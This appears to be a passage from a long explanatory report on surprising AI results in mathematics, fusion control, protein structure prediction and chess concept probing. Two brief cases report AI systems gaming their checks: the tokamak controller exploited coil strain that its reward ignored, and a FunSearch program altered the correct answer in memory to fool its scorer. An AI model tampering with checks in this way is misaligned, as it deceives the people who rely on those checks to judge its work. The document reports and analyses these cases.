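AlphaProof learns little from a hard theorem if every attempt to prove it fails. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues therefore ran more reinforcement learning after AlphaProof had received the problem. A language model wrote a very large number of variants, such as special cases and related statements, and AlphaProof trained on these alongside the original. Each variant it solved could change the policy it used on the rest. Some variants are easy enough to solve, so AlphaProof can learn from them, much as a game-playing system learns from an equally matched opponent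 in self-play.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal standard. Hassabis describes this as the first medal-standard result by an AI system.

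The conditions were easier than those for the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the translation means the same as the original problem.

### The tokamak and the wrong coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, for research on nuclear fusion. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years refining the controllers for their tokamak. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind worked with them to train a neural network to control it by reinforcement learning, and published the results in 2022. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers,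 recalls that the physicists watched "in awe" when the first controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, because they had thought it impossible.

The controller had done this partly with coils that the machine's builders had installed for another purpose. Using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller says an engineer would not have tried it, but the controller had no information about the strain. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy, but they asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed those coils from the controller's possible actions and retrained it, and the new version also controlled the plasma.

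The first strategy differs from most unintended solutions in games because it worked in the real machine and achieved what the researchers wanted. The reward did not account for the strain this strategy caused. The fix was cruder than a penalty for strain, since it also ruled out gentle uses of the coils that might have helped. But a penalty would have needed a good estimate of the strain, and a mistake could have damaged the reactor.

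Dharna and colleagues conclude that the greatest dangers may come from limits so obvious to experts that nobody writes them down. One interview cannot establish how common such omissions are, but the physicists knew about the strain and still could not object to the strategy until they saw it.

### Surprises without reinforcement learning

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of them in line, from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points are in line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch found a cap set of 512, compared with the previous record of 496.

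FunSearch's language model wrote a short function that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program used the priorities to choose points. Alex Novikov, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that he had not expected this to work so well. He credits the gradual improvement of the code for the result, since the language models of the time were simple and knew nothing advanced about the problem.

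The developers could also read that code, and on a related problem they noticed that one function treated positions four places apart in the same way. They confirmed that the resulting set had the same symmetry, then told FunSearch to look only for symmetric sets. This led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension. The discovery depended partly on people, who recognised the pattern and changed the search.

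Mario Krenn's program used an even simpler method. In 2014, he wanted to find laboratory set-ups that would produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. His program combined lasers, beam splitters and other components at random in a simulator and calculated the resulting quantum state. When a set-up produced useful entanglement, the program added it to its set of components.

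The dimension of entanglement is roughly the number of matching states the particles can share. Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9. A week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair, but the program had arranged the paths so that all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities present at once. So the photons' origin provided another way to entangle them.

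After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group, which he had not known about. Nobody had connected the technique with complex entanglement before. Krenn says that neither he nor his co-authors invented the main idea of the resulting paper. They later noticed that the number of ways to combine the photon sources grew as 1, 1, 6, 6240, a sequence already known in graph theory, and used that connection to make further discoveries by hand.

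These cases show that a search can surprise its developers without reinforcement learning. In each one, a program could try many candidates with little computation, check them and build on the good ones. AlphaTensor did the same, and a random walk reached AlphaTensor's best-known result within days. Search with a good check is therefore a more general explanation for these surprises than reinforcement learning.

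Reinforcement learning can still improve the search. Learning from one matrix size helped AlphaTensor with others, and Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier search method that could handle the 4 by 4 problem. AlphaTensor was also the first to find the 47-multiplication method. The random walk's later success does not prove that it was the better method in 2022, because nobody compared the two with equal computing power and equal human design work.

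The quality of the check affects what kind of surprise a search produces.

| System | What improves during the process | Automatic check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Neural network | The array reaches zero | Running time, unless the reward includes it |
| AlphaProof | Neural network | Lean accepts every step | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| Tokamak controller | Neural network | The plasma behaves as required | Strain on the machine |
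| FunSearch | Stock of programs | A scoring program | Some forms of tampering |
| Krenn's program | Toolbox of set-ups | Calculated quantum state | Whether the technique is already known |

FunSearch worked on mathematical problems with an exact definition of a correct answer, but the software that applied the definition had flaws. Novikov says that some of FunSearch's programs returned the wrong type of number, which confused the scorer. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

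### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They are grouped into 372 families of related results, some of which can include several proofs of the same result. According to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in the Free Press Journal, most came from one fixed procedure, though the exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

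International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when OpenAI released the papers.

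OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the 372 families of results it judged significant enough. Because of this selection, dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate. OpenAI said the published results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If the other attempts took equally long, the total would be about 32 hours for each published family.

About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A computer can check the logic of those results, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statements match the claims, whether the results are new and how much they matter. People have to check the other results by reading the proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors.

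OpenAI has disclosed very little about the training. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* repeats the company's September statement that a model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". The data, the reward and the starting model remain unknown. An earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems without Lean or other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company attributed that result partly to advances in reinforcement learning. The 2026 model may use similar training, but that is a guess, so its results are not yet evidence of what reinforcement learning contributes.

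In the first two days, outsiders had barely begun checking the results. The independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called publication the start of a process and said people need time to understand the work. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science does not identify who found the error.

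## Protein structure prediction: surprising capabilities without reinforcement learning

AlphaFold 2 was trained with supervised learning, without the trial and error behind many of the surprises in games and mathematics. Its accuracy in 2020 still astonished the scientists who tested it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021, according to Jumper and colleagues, researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins but knew the amino acid sequences of billions. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that the known structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

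### A blind test every two years

Some early successes in structure prediction may have involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. In 1994, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a blind test to rule this out. The test became known as the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

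Every two years, the CASP organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined or are about to determine, and release only their sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

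The main score, GDT, measures how much of the protein's backbone is in nearly the right place. The assessors lay one structure over the other and calculate

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a model has 70% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å, it scores 90. Random models score about 20, and a score of 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in laboratory structures.

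DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with the system now known as AlphaFold 1. Its network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure looked for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 1 ranked first, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. In the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that the second-best method had improved by about as much as he would expect between rounds, and that AlphaFold 1 had added roughly one more round's worth of progress.

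### How AlphaFold 2 learned

DeepMind entered a completely different system, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. It receives a protein's sequence and those of related proteins, lined up so that matching positions can be compared. It can also use up to four templates, which are known structures of related proteins.

The related sequences contain clues about the shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can make a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so such pairs tend to change together as the protein evolves.

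The first part of the network repeatedly exchanges information between the related sequences and a table of estimates for every pair of amino acids. The developers organised the calculations on this table around triangles, because the distances in a real structure have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, A cannot be more than 9 Å from C. The second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves and rotates them into place. It can temporarily break the chain, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once. The network then feeds the result back through both parts to refine it.

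The developers trained the network by comparing its predicted atom positions with those in structures determined in the laboratory and adjusting it to reduce the differences. They also hid or changed some amino acids in the related sequences and trained the network to restore them, which encouraged it to learn which positions change together.

A network trained only on laboratory structures was already highly accurate. Jumper and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from the first network's confident predictions and the rest from laboratory structures. For each predicted structure, the new network received fewer related sequences than the first had used, so it had to reach the same answer from less information.

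AlphaFold 2's training on its own predicted structures differed from self-play because the only filter on those predictions was the network's own confidence, and nothing checked whether they were right. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the rules of Go determined who won each game. AlphaFold 2 also had no actions to choose and received no reward.

Hassabis nevertheless presents AlphaFold as a continuation of AlphaGo. In his anniversary essay, he writes that AlphaGo's success in a vast search space showed that such methods could help with the complexity of the physical world, and that the company started with protein folding. The two projects shared an organisation and some people, including David Silver, an AlphaFold 2 author, but they used different training methods.

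### The result and what people had expected

Progress in CASP largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. Predictions then improved quickly for the hardest targets, which had no related structure available as a guide.

| Round | Best scores on the hardest targets | DeepMind's entry |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | About 40 | None |
| CASP13, 2018 | Above 60 | AlphaFold 1 |
| CASP14, 2020 | About 85 | AlphaFold 2 |

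AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all its targets, and other groups did better on only four of them. Its median backbone error, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best group. The other groups had improved too, and by 2020 automatic prediction servers were about as accurate as the best entries of 2018.

The assessors first knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. At a meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues offered a test on which cheating was impossible because nobody knew the answer. They had X-ray measurements of a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane but had been unable to work out its structure for almost a decade. X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to locate the atoms, but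 a sufficiently accurate model can supply it. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, and the researchers readily solved the structure with it. The next-best models scored about 55 and were poor starting points.

After CASP13, AlQuraishi published a forecast that the median score would be between 70 and 90 by 2022. AlphaFold 2 passed the top of that range two years early. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he recalls that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. He did not write that down at the time, so the published range is better evidence of how far the result exceeded his expectations.

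CASP's organisers also mistakenly assumed that programs would need to represent physical forces, or something like them, to reach atomic accuracy, so in 2008 they added a category for refining existing models. No refined model in 2020 was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2's direct predictions. Jumper and colleagues did run a physical calculation at the end, but it only removed small, physically impossible details in the geometry and did not make the structures more accurate.

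Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem was too hard for the human mind to solve. AlQuraishi thinks it was easier, in some ways, than the field had expected. They can both be right, since a network may learn in 11 days of training what people cannot write as rules by hand. That training also depended on protein structures determined through decades of laboratory work.

### Complexes from a network trained on single chains

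Most proteins work by interacting with other molecules. CASP's 2020 press release on the result, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research*, described complexes of several proteins as "a next frontier". AlphaFold 2 was trained only on single chains, but soon after its release, users found that it could help predict complexes if they joined the sequences with a flexible linker, so that the input resembled one long protein (*Evaluation of AlphaFold-Multimer prediction on multi-chain protein complexes*).

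In *Improved prediction of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold2*, Bryant, Pozzati and Elofsson (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on pairs of different proteins and obtained acceptable models for 63% of them. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that AlphaFold 2 was not just reproducing complexes from its training data. *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning* tested a method built on AlphaFold 2 on 17 pairs whose structures had appeared after that training data ended. The method produced acceptable or better models for 15 of them. Docking the two predicted proteins with a conventional program worked for fewer than half.

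Some proteins form groups with copies of themselves. For 87 proteins, *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* compared AlphaFold 2's scores for a single chain with its scores for groups of different sizes. The highest score corresponded to the correct number of copies for 71 of them, including 28 of the 30 proteins that remain single and 29 of the 35 that form pairs, but only 7 of the 13 that form groups of four.

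The training data may partly explain this ability. It includes laboratory structures of chains whose shapes depended on partners, so the network could learn those shapes without seeing the partners. In one case, it correctly predicted a protein made of three intertwined identical chains, although the input did not specify that there were three. However, the network could not learn directly from single chains how two different proteins fit together. It may have applied what it learned about contacts within a chain to contacts between chains.

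AlphaFold 2's unplanned ability to predict protein complexes had limits. It had trouble with antibodies bound to their targets and with proteins that touch over a small area, according to *From complete cross-docking to partners identification and binding sites predictions*. DeepMind later trained a version specifically for complexes. AlphaFold 3 extended the task to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

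### Low confidence and missing shapes

AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The developers trained this score to predict accuracy, and it worked well on structures published after the training data. A low score can also hint at disorder, the biologists' term for stretches of protein with no fixed shape, because the network may have low confidence where there is no single structure to predict.

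Low confidence alone cannot establish that a region is disordered, because the network may lack information. For example, its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a bacterial enzyme with a region that had no visible structure in the experiment. AlphaFold 2's five submitted models included two different shapes for that region. The organisers caution that there is too little experimental data on disorder to judge such predictions properly.

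A good prediction can also score poorly if the protein changes shape. Two of AlphaFold 2's five lowest-scoring predictions were for proteins that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on flexible molecules in solution. One of these proteins moves between several shapes, and AlphaFold 2 may have predicted a real shape that differed from the structure used for scoring.

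### Evidence for a learned energy function

A protein normally folds into a shape with low free energy, a physical quantity that depends on its sequence and shape. A program that could estimate this energy accurately could distinguish good shapes from bad ones without using related sequences, but it would still have to find the right shape among an enormous number of possibilities.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned to judge shapes in this way, and that it needed related sequences mainly to find a promising shape. To test this, they gave it a protein's sequence without any related sequences, and put a candidate shape where a template would normally go. They hid the candidate's amino acids and most of its side chains, because early trials had shown that the network became overconfident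 if the candidate's sequence closely matched the target's.

For each candidate, Roney and Ovchinnikov multiplied three numbers: the network's confidence in the local details, its confidence in the overall shape, and the similarity between the candidate and the structure the network produced. They needed the similarity because AlphaFold 2 could change a bad candidate into a good structure and assign the result high confidence.

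The test set has 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidates of varying quality. The table compares this score with Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function, and DeepAccNet, a network trained to assess models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ranked every candidate correctly.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average similarity of the top choice to the real structure |
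|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

When AlphaFold 2 was given neither related sequences nor a candidate shape, its predictions for these proteins had an average similarity of only 0.408. The model could therefore recognise a good shape much more reliably than it could find one.

Some of these proteins may have been in the network's training data, so Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested it on CASP14 targets, which were not. For each target, it chose among the 150 most accurate server predictions, and its choices were better than those of every model-assessment method entered in the competition.

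If AlphaFold 2 could evaluate shapes but not find them, adding a search should help. Roney and Ovchinnikov connected two copies of the network. One turned an arbitrary sequence into a candidate shape, and the other scored how well the target sequence fit that shape. They repeatedly adjusted the arbitrary sequence to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, this gave a clearly better structure than AlphaFold 2 found on its own. For some others, the search got stuck on a poor, low-confidence shape. The scoring copy worked roughly like the value estimate in a Go program, although nobody had trained it to guide a search.

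Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, to mean a function that has its best value near the real structure and broadly reflects how likely other shapes are. They do not claim that the network calculates physical energy.

### Learned physics or recall

A network could score well on these tests by learning general rules about how atoms fit together, or by memorising the shapes of similar proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reject simple pattern recognition as an explanation, because the number of possible arrangements at this level of accuracy is astronomically larger than the number in the training data. But they also doubt that the network learned physical forces as scientists understand them. Three CASP14 targets bind zinc or haem, an iron-containing molecule. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the parts of the protein around them, though its calculation included neither. Forces alone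 would not explain why a protein was shaped around something absent from the calculation, so the network had probably learned that similar sequences usually have this shape.

Binding experiments provide another test. In *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025) studied LC8, a small protein that binds to a short segment of each of its many partners. They compared AlphaFold's scores for known partners with its scores for sequences that do not bind. Some of the non-binding sequences were partners altered by replacing the three amino acids that anchor them to LC8 with alanine, a small amino acid.

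With suitable cut-offs, the scores misclassified 8% of the nonbinders as binders and 20% of the binders as nonbinders. If the network had only memorized which protein families bind LC8, it should have classified the altered partners as binders too. But the nonbinders also included unrelated sequences, so the 8% error rate does not show the effect of the alterations alone.

The scores were less useful for predicting how strongly a partner binds. The best score accounted for about 61% of the variation in binding strength among partners with the usual anchor, and 29% among the rest. Both figures are probably too high, because Walker and colleagues picked the strongest of several relationships they tried. They conclude that AlphaFold learned "an inaccurate energy function" that is still useful.

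Proteins that switch between folds create a different problem. Lymphotactin, for example, converts between two unrelated structures, and a single prediction can show at most one of them. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) discusses such proteins and cites an earlier paper, *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*. These failures are evidence against the idea that AlphaFold 2 models a protein's whole range of behaviour. They are weaker evidence about whether it learned an energy function, because its developers trained it to produce the one structure most likely to appear in the database. Even if it had learned a function with a low point for each fold, it might report only one. Walker and colleagues note that AlphaFold can predict alternative shapes for some proteins.

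*Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) suggests that similarities between related proteins can lead AlphaFold to make false predictions. At a threshold that only 1% of noninteracting cases would pass, AlphaFold detected 81% of the pairs formed by different proteins but only 22% of those formed by two copies of the same protein. The high-scoring false positives often had relatives that do form groups with their own copies. This correlation would be expected if AlphaFold's predictions depended partly on how a protein's relatives behave, even when the protein itself behaves differently. However, similar surfaces in related proteins could also produce it.

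Physicists can also compare the network's confidence with energies calculated from quantum mechanics. *A quantum-mechanical framework for million-atom scale biological systems* made this comparison for three AlphaFold structures, the largest with 1,447 amino acids. Three proteins are too few to establish how closely confidence follows energy in general.

The most convincing account lies between learning physics and recalling known structures. Walker and colleagues cite Duignan's proposal that the network learned an approximation of the real energy function. Its training data consist mostly of structures at low points of that function, so the approximation should be accurate near those points and less accurate at higher energies, where it had few examples. That would explain why AlphaFold 2 can rank candidate shapes so well but gives only a rough guide to binding strength. It also implies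 that success on natural proteins is a poor predictor of how the program will handle altered ones.

Later networks confirm that a model can learn about protein structure without an explicit theory of forces. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes protein language models, which train on hundreds of millions of sequences and develop internal representations that encode structural information. One system, ESMFold, uses such representations to predict structures without first collecting related sequences for each protein. Researchers used it to predict structures for more than 600 million proteins from environmental samples.

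### Choosing a sequence

In protein design, the reverse of structure prediction, the designer starts with a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. Roney and Ovchinnikov used AlphaFold 2 for this by repeatedly adjusting a sequence to fit a desired backbone. On average, 29.1% of the amino acids matched those of the natural protein with that backbone, about as many as with design methods based on Rosetta. The procedure used the network's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the sequence would affect the score, and involved no reinforcement learning.

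In *Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning*, Eastman, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to design RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. The agent had to find a sequence that a computer model would fold into a given pattern of paired bases. After training on random targets, it beat all previous algorithms on a set of 100 puzzles from Eterna, a game in which people design RNA. It had learned some, but not all, of the advanced strategies that Eterna players had identified. Eastman and colleagues suggest that its training targets may not have required the strategies it did not learn.

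The agent solved its puzzles in simulation. If the folding model was wrong about a sequence, the agent could solve the puzzle with a molecule that would not fold correctly in a test tube. CASP14, by contrast, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with measurements of real proteins.

### The comparison with AlphaGo

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaGo both performed far better than many experts had expected, but only AlphaGo chose between actions. AlphaFold 2 refines an estimate of a protein's structure in one fixed calculation, without playing out alternatives and comparing their results. This refinement can still look like a search. Jumper and colleagues trained extra components to show the network's current structure at 192 stages of a prediction. The network reached its final structure almost immediately for one bacterial protein, but for ORF8, a coronavirus protein, it rearranged large parts many times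 and settled on a good structure only near the end.

AlphaFold 2's surprising output was a set of accurate structures, with no strategy comparable to the shoulder hit at move 37. Go players could study a program's move and try it in their own games, while protein scientists built AlphaFold 2 itself into their methods. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reported that the most successful approaches at the next CASP, in 2022, all incorporated it.

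## Studies of what the networks learned and what people learned from them

To test what AlphaFold 2 had learned, researchers mostly gave it unusual inputs and compared its confidence scores. With AlphaZero, researchers have also examined the numbers its network calculates between receiving a chess position and proposing a move. Others have studied people who train with game-playing programs, to find out whether they play better and whether they learned new ideas or only copied moves.

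### How a concept probe works

Each layer of a neural network turns its input numbers into new numbers called activations. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. A concept probe tests whether a simple calculation on these activations can recover a concept human players recognise, such as how safe the king is.

To build probes, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, needed a numerical value for each concept in each position. They took many of these values from Stockfish 8, whose developers had written separate functions for king safety, threats, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and other features. They also wrote 116 functions of their own, which detect things such as forks, pins and weaknesses in the pawn structure. A probe for king safety predicts Stockfish's king-safety number as

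w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where the z's are the activations of one layer, the w's are weights and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues chose weights that gave small errors on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They then tested the probe on new positions.

For concepts measured on a scale, they scored the probe with

r² = 1 − E / E₀

where E is the probe's average squared error and E₀ is the error from guessing the concept's average value every time. If E₀ is 4 and E is 1, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

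The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one could calculate king safety from the locations of the pieces, and its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues trained probes directly on the board position. The board contains everything needed to calculate king safety, so if a probe does well on a layer's activations and badly on the board, the network has already done much of the calculation. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to make sure that a probe could not succeed at an arbitrary task.

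### Which chess concepts appear, and when

McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to every layer at many points during one million training steps, each a single adjustment of the network. The network was never trained on human games. At the start, its parameters were random and the probes could recover few of the more complex concepts. Starting at about step 32,000, many concepts became easier to predict.

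The accuracy of probes in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position followed this pattern. It was poor until about step 16,000. By step 64,000, r² was above 0.75 at the tenth layer, and it levelled off at around step 128,000, with almost nine-tenths of the training remaining. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in this early period.

The layer at which a concept appears gives a clue to how the network calculates it. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead by itself, before the tree search began. Training makes this more likely because it adjusts the policy to match search results.

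They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the human concepts. Early in training, material (the number and type of pieces on each side) was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important relatively late.

The match with human concepts was incomplete. Some probes scored close to zero at every layer and every stage of training, and many of these concerned pawns. The probes may have missed these features even if AlphaZero represented them. A board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so a probe may need many activations to describe them, and the penalty on the probe's weights makes this difficult.

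McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a capture that is about to happen because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe was probably wrong in these positions because the network's activations reflected the capture and Stockfish's evaluation did not.

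### Present in the network, but perhaps not used

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept. The network may not use this information, or it may represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. If kings tend to be safer when the queens are off the board, a probe that detected only the queens would predict king safety fairly well, even on new positions.

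Researchers could test whether the network uses a concept by changing it and seeing whether the chosen move changes, but in chess it is hard to change one concept without changing another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. Moving the queen out of danger would also put the king in check, so either could explain a change in AlphaZero's choice. Researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but they might produce a combination that no real position would cause.

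Probes for threats and differences in material worked best in the early layers of the trained network and much worse in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in later calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of chess network. Probes recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers and 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The result fits that description, but it also fits the more ordinary explanations that McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero, because a failed probe does not show what, if anything, has replaced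 the human concept.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not, so they started from AlphaZero's own searches.

They first searched AlphaZero's games for positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A 75-point gap means the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

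In each position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that the search preferred with one that it rated clearly lower. They recorded the activations after every move in both lines and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in the worse line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If v measures how active a player's pieces are, for example, the inequality means that the pieces are at least as active throughout the preferred line. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece.

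They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off a few moves later, which ruled out more candidates for v. Among those left, they favoured vectors with most weights at or near zero, and they call the result a concept vector. Because v has 16,384 weights and far fewer conditions to meet, some vector will nearly always fit, even if no general idea lies behind the plan. Most of the evidence that there is one therefore has to come from two later tests.

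In one stage, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. They looked for other positions in which the concept's vector distinguished the preferred line from a worse one. They then took an earlier copy of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to match the final network's policy on some of the positions, and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

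For the concepts that remained, the student learned more from the selected positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. However, training on the selected positions also improved the student's results on random positions more than training on random positions did. The selected positions may therefore have been good teaching material in general, so the student's progress is not clear evidence that it learned one specific idea.

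The other test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

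"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. A concept could meet this definition without being new to people, because grandmasters might know it but rarely get a chance to use it, or might avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock.

In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5 and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

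Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues claim only that combining the two is new. They admit that the common thread between puzzles for the same concept is not always clear. To describe the concept, they measured how it related to ones that people had already labelled, and found links to space (the amount of the board a player controls) and to recapturing material. These links make the concept easier to describe, but they do not give players a definition they could apply.

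### Four grandmasters before and after study

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn the concepts. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. They counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

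| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

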